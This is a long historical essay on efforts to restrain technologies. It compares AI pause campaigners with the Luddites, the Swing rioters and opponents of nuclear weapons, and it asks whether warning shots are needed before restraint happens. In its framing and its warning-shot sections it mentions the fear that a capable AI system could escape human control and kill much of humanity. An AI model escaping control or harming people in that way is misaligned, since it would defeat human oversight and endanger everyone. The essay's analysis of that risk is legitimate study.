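# Why people try to stop a technology: job losses, fear of catastrophe and the role of warning shots

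## What are the two motives, and what counts as a warning shot?

Technological restraint means delaying, limiting or giving up the development or use of a technology that someone has reason to pursue. Workers, campaigners, scientists and governments have all tried it, for different reasons. The Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, broke machines that threatened their livelihoods. After 1945, a mass movement campaigned against nuclear weapons because nuclear war could kill millions of people. Artificial intelligence (AI) now attracts both kinds of opposition. Some people expect it to take their work, and others fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity.

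Opposition to a technology has an economic motive when the opponents are losing work or wages to it, or expect to soon. It has a catastrophic motive when they think the technology might cause a very large disaster that has not yet happened. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, used this contrast to argue that campaigners for a pause in AI development have less in common with the Luddites than with opponents of nuclear weapons. But he noted that those opponents could cite Hiroshima, while there had been no comparable event with AI. We have to look to history to judge whether a movement that fears a catastrophe can make progress before a smaller one demonstrates the danger, and the answer depends a good deal on how we define these terms.

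### What counts as restraint

A government or a company can restrain a technology's development or its use. Edward Teller, one of the physicists behind the American hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It never got past the design stage, so this was restraint on development. The treaties that ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War restrained use, since the technology already existed. Both examples come from *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's survey of abandoned technologies, published by Verfassungsblog. A limit on use leaves the device and the knowledge of how to build another in existence, so somebody has to keep enforcing the limit.

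Restraint also varies in length. A moratorium is a formal or informal halt that its supporters intend to be temporary or to last until certain conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end. Maas uses "restraint" only for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay separately. But a delay can also be very long. The Ottoman Empire adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*).

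The last part of the definition requires that someone had reason to pursue the technology, which excludes machines that nobody wanted. The research group AI Impacts is stricter in its collection of case studies, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It includes a case only if an actor passed up substantial value because the technology would have harmed other people. A firm that dropped a product because it cost too much would not count.

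Telling the two apart is hard. Maas thinks that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones nobody built. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit protest with a cancellation that happened mainly because of money. In 1971 the US Senate cut funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, after more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied for the cut. Harrison left the case out of his comparison because escalating costs and technical problems may have mattered more.

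### Where the two motives differ

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, has seen audiences doubt both the fear of job losses and the fear of catastrophe. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) describes a talk he gave to about a dozen technology executives a few years after DeepMind began. He warned them that AI could put large numbers of people out of work, and he closed with a cartoon of a mob carrying clubs and torches. The executives asked why the economic indicators showed no sign of this. Some years later he sat in a university seminar where a professor argued that one person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people" with a synthetic pathogen. There was no indicator to ask about for that risk, and the audience instead objected that such diseases must be difficult to make, or that someone could surely lock down the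 databases.

The two motives rest on different kinds of evidence. People can observe job losses once they begin, but they have to infer an unprecedented disaster from an argument, and a reluctant listener can always doubt some step of it. The harms also differ in timing, scale and who suffers them. A weaver who has lost his trade to a machine is already suffering a limited harm that affects only people like him, while someone who fears an AI takeover fears a future harm that has no obvious upper limit and would affect everyone, including the AI's builders.

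These differences do not always occur together. Suleyman's warning to the executives was about jobs, but it was a forecast, and he added that AI might also do the kinds of new jobs that had employed displaced workers in the past. Losses on that scale would affect workers in many trades. The protesters who forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned in Kazakhstan for 1989 were objecting to the harm from explosions already taking place in their own republic, although the weapons also threatened everyone.

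People also have reasons other than these two motives. In Harrison's interpretation, European opponents of genetically modified crops thought mainly about whether the technology was morally acceptable and hardly about risk.

### "Have We Ever Said No?"

Harrison was answering a question that Suleyman had put in those words. Suleyman calls the underlying problem containment, by which he means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if need be close down a technology. (He has since narrowed the word. In January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he was using it for the limits that developers enforce on an AI system.)

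His answer in the book is very nearly "no", and he holds that proliferation is the default. His evidence is the record of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread through a whole economy and lead to further inventions. He counts 24 before the present one, all of which spread across the globe, according to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. Some societies tried to keep such technologies out. The Ottomans held back printing, Japan's shoguns shut out most of the world and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all of them eventually gave way. Nuclear weapons are his one partial exception, though he qualifies it because they are extremely difficult to build and the world has come close to nuclear war anyway. For AI, Suleyman and Bhaskar call a series of moratoriums "Unlikely" because they cannot see states or companies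 unilaterally giving up so much commercial and strategic value. They group bans, boycotts and moratoriums as a "Luddite reaction".

Harrison has two replies. One is that a technology can spread in the long run and still be slow to arrive. Ottoman policy on printing failed as a ban but was very successful in delaying the technology. Harrison argues that even a short pause might be vital if the danger from AI is as great as its critics believe. This seems right, so the same history can support either man, depending on whether one asks if restraint lasted or if it delayed the technology.

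The other reply is that Suleyman chose the wrong comparison. AI may well resemble electricity as a technology, but the prospects of stopping it depend on who is pushing it forward and why. Individual tinkerers developed many of the older general-purpose technologies, whereas a handful of very rich companies develop the leading AI models, amid rivalry between the United States and China. It is not clear whether this makes AI easier or harder to stop. A government can find a few large companies more easily than a thousand workshops, but those companies can also spend far more on lobbying.

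Harrison therefore chooses his comparisons using two sets of questions. "Drivers for development" covers who is building the technology, what they stand to gain in knowledge, strategic advantage and profit, how much lobbying power they have, and what the public would lose without the technology. "Motivations for restraint" covers the opponents' side: whether the risk they perceive is current or future, whether it is catastrophic, whether there has been a clear warning shot, and whether the technology offers the public large benefits. His six cases are experiments in cooling the planet with reflective particles, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damaged the ozone layer (CFCs), and genetically modified crops.

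AI campaigners differ from the Luddites in their motives. Few supporters of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on powerful models, were protesting in 2023 because their own jobs were at immediate risk. Most feared a future catastrophe, which makes them more like the opponents of nuclear weapons. Harrison concedes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and that motives may matter less than drivers in determining whether restraint succeeds. His comparison is also limited to activists, and people who never join a protest group may dislike AI for different reasons.

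Harrison is a little unfair to Suleyman when he writes that the book's proposals do not include slowing AI down. *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review by Mitcham and Fuchs, lists a slowdown, perhaps through export controls, as the third of the book's ten recommendations, and building social movements for containment as the ninth. It also quotes Suleyman's view that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could halt AI, as opposed to slowing it.

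Harrison's research was also thin, as he acknowledges. He spent two to five hours reading about each case, asked experts what he had missed, and disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests. His figures for the influence of protest, such as a 30 to 50 percentage point increase in the chance of Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops, are personal estimates. A bigger problem is that he looked for episodes in which protest might have worked, so his collection can show that restraint is possible but not how often people tried for it and failed.

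### Warning shots, fire alarms, trigger events and focusing events

A warning shot is an event that shows a technology's capacity for disaster while leaving time to prevent a worse one. One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which released some radioactive gas but did too little harm to measure. Some writers use a much stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites one that requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe itself, and to lower the risk of human extinction by making people worry about the next catastrophe. Three Mile Island doesn't meet that definition, and even Hiroshima probably doesn't.

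In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "fire alarm" for something that creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. When the alarm rings in an office, nobody has to risk looking foolish by being the first to leave. A fire alarm in this sense need not involve any damage. Something close to one happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, then drew the conclusion a fire alarm is meant to produce: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." But Mark Zuckerberg of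 Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not join the call, and President Trump rejected it, so it did not fully establish common knowledge that it was time to act.

In the study of protest, a trigger event is any publicised event that brings many people into a movement, whether or not it did harm. One example is the 1997 announcement that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The cloning hurt nobody and had little to do with crops, but AI Impacts lists it among the events behind the rise in European opposition to genetically modified food in the late 1990s.

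Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for something that draws governments' attention to a problem. John Kingdon, as quoted in *During Disaster* (2021), used it for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience that gives a problem the "little push" it needs. The push is one part of his theory of policy windows, the short periods when change becomes possible. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so that he could study such events systematically, and in *After Disaster* he applies it to sudden calamities such as earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill fits this definition well. The tanker spilled some 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act and began to phase in double hulls.

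An event can be several of these at once. The meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 showed the harm a reactor could do, brought protesters onto German streets in large numbers and put nuclear power at the top of the German government's agenda. Harrison uses "warning shot" and "trigger event" for many of the same episodes. The distinction still matters, because Dolly the cloned sheep was a trigger event but not a warning shot. Anyone who merges the two terms will wrongly conclude that every successful movement followed a warning shot.

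### Three claims about warning shots

People who say a technology needs its Hiroshima may mean that a warning shot is necessary for restraint, sufficient for it, or only helpful.

The essay *Warning shots* comes close to saying that warning shots are necessary: "Without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." A single technology that people restrained before any warning shot would refute the strict claim that one is always necessary, but not the weaker claim that people tend not to act without one. The answer also depends on what counts as a warning shot. If only a global catastrophe counts, the claim is almost certainly false, and if any alarming piece of news counts, it is almost impossible to refute. The essay's own example is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which alarmed Americans into building more rockets rather than restraining the technology.

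The same thing could happen after an AI disaster, which is one reason to doubt that a warning shot is enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out conditions that an event would have to meet: it must surprise people, make them blame AI, and turn them against further development instead of persuading them to invest more. It must also come early enough. A contributor to the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suspects that a really large one might arrive after the point of no return. The same contributor cites a study in which people sceptical about AI risk would have raised their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The increase may be so small because the sceptics expected the warning shot to work, with a strong public reaction reducing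 the danger.

The mildest of the three claims is that a warning shot helps. Harrison makes this claim because he thinks such events mobilise opinion, though he cites opposition to genetically modified crops as a mass movement that had no warning shot. The claim is also the hardest to test, because no single counterexample can settle it and one has to estimate what would have happened without the event. For example, AI Impacts reports that safety rules were already tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident. This makes it hard to tell how far the accident explains why American utilities did not begin building a new plant for decades afterwards.

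## What were the machine breakers trying to stop, and did they succeed?

English workers broke machines in several waves between 1811 and 1832. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in the Midlands and the North, mostly in 1811 and 1812, with smaller outbreaks until early 1817. Farm labourers broke threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and 1822, and across much of southern England in the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. These are the standard examples of opposition with an economic motive. Many of the machines were old, most of the breakers were asking for something other than abolition, and in a few trades and districts the machines stayed out of use for years. "Luddite" has since become an insult for anyone who dislikes a new technology, which misleadingly implies that the workers hated machines as such and were bound to lose.

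### Stocking frames, shearing frames and power looms

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. Many rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work. The knitters objected to low rates of pay, payment in goods instead of cash, the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship, and the use of wide frames to make "cut-ups", which were cheap, poor-quality stockings. They did not object to the stocking frame itself, which was about two centuries old.

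Their first protest did no lasting damage. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes how knitters at the village of Arnold broke into workshops in February and early March 1811, removed the jack-wires from the frames and left them in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March a crowd gathered in Nottingham market place to complain, and magistrates dispersed it. That night some of its members destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. Two weeks later a public meeting condemned the attacks but resolved to restore pay to its earlier level, and by late April the district was quiet.

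The attacks resumed in the autumn, when trade was worse and hosiers were using more wide frames, on which they could employ women for less money. On 10 November a group of knitters attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One attacker was shot dead, but the others got in and smashed all the wide frames, leaving the standard frames alone. By February 1812 the Midland Luddites had destroyed about 1,000 frames out of some 25,000.

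The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire, by contrast, did want to get rid of a machine, the shearing frame. They finished woollen cloth by shearing its raised surface by hand, which took great skill, and the frame did the same job mechanically. Early in 1812 they raided workshops around Huddersfield and then Leeds. Within a fortnight they had broken most of the frames, or the owners had disabled them first, except in the largest Leeds mills. Large mills were harder to attack. About 300 men wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, but three days later the defenders of William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds drove off an attack and killed two Luddites. Some of the croppers then decided to kill the mill owners, and murdered one of them, William Horsfall.

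In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom, but the protests were also about food prices and radical politics. One crowd of spinners, carters and colliers joined a food riot at Macclesfield in April 1812, then turned to a steam-powered factory at Edgley and eventually broke its looms. The main thing the three regions shared was the name "General Ludd", which letter-writers in all of them invoked. It came from a Ned Lud who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779.

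### Petitions first, then hammers

Most of these workers had tried other methods. The National Archives' *Record revealed* lists petitions, public protests and letters to officials and industrialists alongside the machine breaking. The Midland knitters asked Parliament in the 1770s to regulate their wages and the use of apprentices. When their bill failed, they destroyed about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them.

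An old law protected woollen workers by barring employers from hiring anyone who had not served an apprenticeship. A weavers' society in Gloucestershire, with some 3,000 members, campaigned to extend it to the new loom shops, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. A petition from the period supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures. Weavers in the North won a 20% pay rise by striking, but lost it when trade slackened in late 1810. Griffin follows the historian E. P. Thompson in seeing Luddism as a reaction to this withdrawal of protection. For generations magistrates and Parliament had at least sometimes enforced customary rules about work, but now they were leaving such matters to the market.

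The petitioners mostly wanted rules about who could work a machine, what it could make and what the work paid. Parliament could have granted much of this without banning any new machines.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, according to the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952). In February 1812 ministers also introduced a bill to raise the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' exile in a penal colony to death.

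Several members of both Houses objected to the bill. In the Commons on 20 February, an MP named Hutchinson said he did not defend the outrages but did not believe the bill could stop them (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 February 1812 vol 21 cc859-66*). The poet Lord Byron attacked it a week later in his first speech to the House of Lords (History of Information, *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*). Other peers entered a formal protest, complaining that ministers had copied the bill's list of offences from an earlier Act that had never imposed death for any of them (Hansard, *HL Deb 02 March 1812 vol 21 cc1084-6*).

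Parliament passed the bill anyway. *The Frame Breaking Act* of 1812 justified the new penalty by calling the earlier ones "ineffectual". Hutchinson seems to have been right, at least in the short run, because the breaking in the Midlands continued into March despite the Act and the extra troops. A second *Frame Breaking Act*, of 1813, set the penalty at transportation for life or at least seven years. In 1817 a third Act, on the *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames*, brought back the death penalty until August 1820. The courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813, though not all of them for breaking machines.

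### "Collective bargaining by riot"

Hobsbawm argued that workers broke machines for two different reasons. Sometimes they objected to the machines, but often they wanted to force an employer to pay more, and for that purpose destroying almost any property would work. He called the second practice "collective bargaining by riot". When he wrote his essay, even good historians could dismiss Luddism as pointless frenzy, which he attributed to confusing the two.

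Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. In the West of England in 1726 and 1727, weavers broke into the houses of masters and strike-breakers and cut up the cloth in the looms. That dispute ended in something close to a collective contract. Neither dispute was about new machines taking jobs.

Hobsbawm argues that this worked for practical reasons. Knitters and weavers were scattered across villages, often worked alone at home, and had no strike fund, so it was hard to stop a hungry neighbour from taking work that a striker had refused. The neighbour could not do that work on a smashed frame. The employer also stood to lose his equipment, which was worse than losing a few weeks' profit.

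Machine breaking was more useful against some firms than others. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters were striking against a firm called J. and George Ray because most of its workers owned their own frames, so they could hurt it by stopping work. Most firms rented frames out, and the clerk thought that destroying those frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce them. A credible threat of damage could be enough to coerce an employer. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a committee of the House of Lords that he did not think the mine owners of the Tyne and Wear could cut wages without risking the destruction of their mines.

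Some workers were also hostile to machines themselves, but Hobsbawm considers this hostility more selective than people assume. Workers wanted to keep their jobs and their customary standard of living, including some independence, and they opposed whatever threatened these. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against labour-saving looms in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719 and against immigrants who worked for less in 1736. Between 1778 and 1780, machine breakers in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

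He also thinks there was surprisingly little of it, partly because of timing. Employers tended to introduce machines when business was good and displaced workers could find other work. By the time a slump came, new workers were running the machines and the old hand-workers had no leverage.

Hobsbawm says that the Midland Luddites were not attacking new machinery, which is hard to reconcile with events at Bulwell, where the attackers broke one type of frame and spared another. They were probably bargaining over pay and objecting to a machine on the same night. Hobsbawm also thought that unions hardly existed in trades where workers destroyed property, but Griffin cites the Wiltshire cloth workers of 1802, who had an early form of union and went on strike as well as burning their employers' property. Griffin acknowledges that he also generalised too far. Matthew Roberts has since shown that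 neither unions nor appeals to the law were central in the Nottinghamshire villages, where more of the machine breaking took place than in the town.

Maxine Berg argues that historians should treat machine breaking as part of a national debate about machinery. The radical journalist William Cobbett's shifting views show how unsettled that debate was. In 1816 he told the Luddites that they had no solid case against machines, because employers who saved on wages in one place would spend the money on wages elsewhere. By 1831 he was asking whether it was best for machine-makers and horses to do the threshing while the parish's labourers did useless work on half-empty stomachs.

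### Captain Swing

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a flail, a wooden stick, during the winter, when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, the fullest statistical study of the Swing riots, report that threshing had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered threshing machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much grain, and with a water-powered one about ten times as much. Farmers could also use women and boys to tend the machines.

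The effect showed up in winter unemployment. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier working paper from the same project, finds that unemployment usually rose by 5.5 percentage points from summer to winter, and by another 2.1 points where the machines had spread. The machines made no difference to summer unemployment.

Labourers had already attacked threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and again in 1822, when the courts tried nearly 120 people and hanged two. Some small farmers, who could not afford the machines and had to compete with larger farmers who could, supported them. At Ditchingham in Norfolk, a farmer named Goose bribed men to break a threshing machine.

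The Swing riots began on 24 August 1830 in the Elham Valley in Kent. A group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers had warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and about two dozen men broke one belonging to a farmer who had ignored the warning. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their later book *Captain Swing*, described the outbreak as unexpected, but Griffin traces it to a long-running local dispute. The offence carried a sentence of up to seven years' transportation, but the magistrates gave the first offenders four days in gaol, partly because they feared reprisals. Labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as a vindication.

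The unrest spread to 45 counties and involved more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also burned barns and ricks and sent threatening letters signed "Swing". They demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, the payments farmers owed to the Church.

The labourers had so many grievances that it isn't obvious the machines caused the riots. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolution had arrived from France and Belgium. In West Sussex, labourers broke threshing machines nearly 40 years after the first one had appeared there. Griffin finds the same pattern in most of the outbreaks from 1811 onwards. The machines were often familiar, and the change was in the state of trade or in how employers used them. So even people who could see a technology harming them might put up with it for decades until a slump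 made it intolerable. Voth, quoted in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), compares the riots to a wildfire, where the interesting question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

### How much did the machines matter?

Caprettini and Voth first had to find out where the threshing machines were, since nobody had kept a record. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with a machine on it, and others came from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in the government's agricultural surveys, then compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

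The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded threshing machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. Part of this difference is to be expected, because people could only break machines where there were some. But arson and other unrest not aimed at machines were also more common in parishes with machines, according to the working paper.

A correlation of this kind could understate or overstate the machines' effect on rioting. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Some unrecorded feature of a parish might also have both attracted machines and angered its labourers, which would make the effect look larger. The ideal test would assign threshing machines to parishes at random and compare how much rioting followed. Without such an experiment, economists often look for an instrument, which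 is something that influences where the machines went but has no other connection with rioting.

Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether threshing machines led to the riots of 1830. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably. Britain's heavy clay soils were hard to work and often waterlogged, so farmers on them tended to grow other cereals and had less use for a machine. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and roughly half as many riots. Labourers' anger could not have changed the soil, and soil should not directly make people riot, so the natural explanation is that it affected riots through the machines.

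The argument fails if soil influenced unrest in some other way. For example, wheat-growing parishes might have been poorer or more crowded. The researchers found that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, spending on poor relief or the share of land under cereals. It was also unrelated to riots before 1830, which is perhaps the most reassuring result, because a parish prone to unrest for other reasons should have had riots earlier too. The working paper estimates that a direct effect of soil would have to account for about three quarters of the whole relationship before the finding lost its statistical significance.

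The size of the effect is harder to interpret. In the simple comparison, each additional recorded machine went with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. With soil as the instrument, the estimate rises to between 6.4 and 6.6 riots per machine, although the average parish had only 0.3 riots. I would not take this higher estimate literally, because the newspaper advertisements used to count machines seem to have missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever advertised one. If the advertisements recorded about one machine in nine, the effect of a single real machine would be somewhat less than one riot, which is still large.

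The link between machines and riots varied from place to place. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, where a displaced thresher had a better chance of finding other work, the link was only a third as strong. It was markedly stronger where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private use, had gone furthest. Enclosure had deprived many labourers of pasture for a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller samples and the researchers had to use simple correlations. They call the findings suggestive, but in an article for LSE Business Review they use them to argue for expanding welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing the machines down.

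### Did the threshing machines come back?

After the riots, the adoption of technology and the rate of patenting in the affected areas "slowed down for decades", according to the working paper's abstract. A parish at the average distance from the riots, about 32 kilometres, had a third more patenting inventors over the following decade than a parish where rioters had broken machines. Newspaper advertisements from 1832 to 1853 show 42% more threshing and mowing machines in parishes at that distance than in parishes where machines had been broken.

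The published article omits this claim. The abstract of the draft that Caprettini and Voth circulated in December 2019 already lacked it, and the results and conclusions of the article published the next year do not cover later adoption or patents. The article does not explain the omission, which may have been for lack of space and does not show that the finding was wrong. But this part of the work did not rest on the soil method. It compared places nearer to and further from the riots, which may have differed in other ways that affected invention.

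Hobsbawm concluded in 1952 that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", and Griffin, using different evidence, finds that in many districts they were not in general use again until the start of the 1840s. Farmers who repaired or replaced a broken machine risked having their barns burned. A delay of about ten years in these districts therefore seems well supported, but the wider effect on invention remains doubtful.

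### Why France may have been different

France had its largest wave of machine breaking in 1789, a generation before the Luddites. In July, as Parisians stormed the Bastille, woollen workers from the town of Darnétal forced their way into the industrial suburbs of Rouen and destroyed English-designed spinning machines. By the end of autumn, crowds in and around Rouen had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those that manufacturers had recently imported from Britain or built to British designs.

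The clearest evidence of how manufacturers reacted comes from Troyes, in Champagne. In September a crowd there killed the mayor, who had been accused on placards of offences related to hoarding and of favouring machines, and wrecked several new spinning machines. The damage was small, but the next day the town's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this would put at least 800 people out of work. In the following months several firms quietly dropped plans to buy more machinery and turned to linen and to fine cotton woven by hand. Manufacturers did not invest substantially in machines again until Napoleon took power ten years later.

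James Hargreaves, the English inventor of the spinning jenny, moved to Nottinghamshire after crowds in Lancashire destroyed his machines in the 1760s. He set up again there even though the county already had a reputation for machine breaking. English manufacturers could expect the state to protect them. French manufacturers in 1789 had seen attacks on machines merge with attacks on tax offices, officials and the social order, and they could not be sure that the authorities would survive, let alone send troops.

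This makes it plausible that machine breaking slowed mechanisation more in France than in England, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Charles Ballot, an early historian of French mechanisation, did not think workers' hostility had been a serious obstacle. The revolutionary government punished later attacks and compensated some owners. War, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled workers also held French industry back, and would have done so even without machine breaking.

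### Delay, without a ban

In England the longest delays came where workers were well organised or employers were half-hearted about the machines. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny out of widespread use there until the end of the 1780s. After the Wiltshire cloth workers' campaign of 1802, most manufacturers in the area held back for several years from using machines to raise and shear the surface of cloth. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had none of these machines during the war, but complained that their number was now "Increasing Every Day". Hobsbawm could not tell how much of this delay was due to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines. During the Swing riots, some farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to break.

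Workers who kept a machine out of their own district could not keep it out of others, and their district might lose the trade altogether. The West of England's woollen industry resisted mechanisation more successfully than any other, and steadily lost ground to Yorkshire. In Saint-Étienne, France, metalworkers burned the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had introduced machines for making forks and other metal goods. He moved his fork-making to the Vosges, where the industry flourished while it died out in Saint-Étienne.

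The workers never obtained a lasting ban. In England they came closest in 1830, when many magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, sent the magistrates a sharp circular insisting that machines were as entitled to legal protection as any other property. Wage concessions were no more secure. On 4 December 1830, when the riots were barely over in much of the south, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its agreement. Some landowners did begin to let small plots of land to labourers, which was a more lasting gain but unrelated to machines.

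But the courts punished many of the Swing rioters. Griffin gives Hobsbawm and Rudé's totals of 1,976 cases, 644 prison sentences and 19 executions. The courts also transported 505 people to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania.

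## Did it take Hiroshima to turn people against nuclear weapons?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths range from about 100,000 to more than 200,000. Most Americans approved of the bombings at the time, and mass protest against nuclear weapons began only in 1954, after an American weapons test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People who say that a technology has not yet had its Hiroshima usually assume, despite this history, that the bombings turned the public against nuclear weapons. Hiroshima seems to have done more to discourage governments from using nuclear weapons again than to stop them from building more.

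### What the scientists expected

Before the bomb was used, some of the scientists who built it argued about how the public would react. In June 1945, seven of them at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) for the government on the politics of the new weapon. They expected a nuclear arms race unless countries agreed to prevent one. They thought agreement would be much harder if the United States first dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, because other countries would then doubt that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They proposed exploding the first bomb "on the desert or a barren island" in front of representatives of the allied countries. They said the United States could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if its allies and its own public approved.

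Franck's committee felt certain that once Americans knew what nuclear weapons could do, they would support every attempt to make their use impossible. Polls had shown that Americans would disapprove of using poison gas against Japan even if it shortened the war.

The committee also thought that any demonstration, even a harmless one, would prove to other countries that an atomic bomb worked and start the arms race in earnest by the next morning. It expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

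Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, passed the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a covering letter in which he disagreed with it. He feared that holding the bomb back would prolong the war and lead to more deaths. He also doubted that anything short of military use would "impress the world with the need for national sacrifices" to secure a lasting peace.

Stimson asked a panel of four physicists, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion. They replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. By Lawrence's account, Oppenheimer argued hardest that a demonstration would convince nobody unless it destroyed a city. But von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that the panel had changed the proposal. Franck's committee wanted to show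 the bomb to America's allies to prepare for postwar arms control, while the panel considered showing it to Japan to force a surrender.

It would not have been easy to impress the Japanese government without killing people. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that the flash from a bomb over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it. The explosion would also have left no lasting damage to inspect. A bomb over the forested mountains near the city would at least have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide.

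Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, tried to reach the President directly. In his petition of 3 July, which 59 people at the laboratory signed, he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. In *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) warned that a country that set the precedent of using it might have to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". He never submitted this version, but rewrote it to win more support.

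Edward Teller, the physicist who later planned a ten-gigaton bomb, declined to help Szilard. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon and thought the only hope was to give people the facts, which might convince everybody that another war would be fatal. Teller (1945) wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for that purpose.

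James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, took a similar view. *From Triumph to Terror*, an extract from Jennet Conant's biography of him, reports that his main argument for using the bomb in combat was that this would prove its "devastating strength" and so make countries realise war had become too destructive. He expected Americans to recoil from the bomb when the relief of victory wore off, as they had from the weapons of the First World War.

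Franck and Conant both expected the public to turn against the bomb once it understood what the bomb could do. They disagreed about whether people could understand this without seeing a ruined city.

### Most Americans approved

Hiroshima did not turn the public against nuclear weapons in 1945. In a poll that began the day after the Nagasaki bombing, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved (Gallup, 2005). In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald finds that only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested at first.

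Approval had fallen well below that level by 1990, when Gallup next asked the question. The latest survey, from Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), found the country almost evenly divided.

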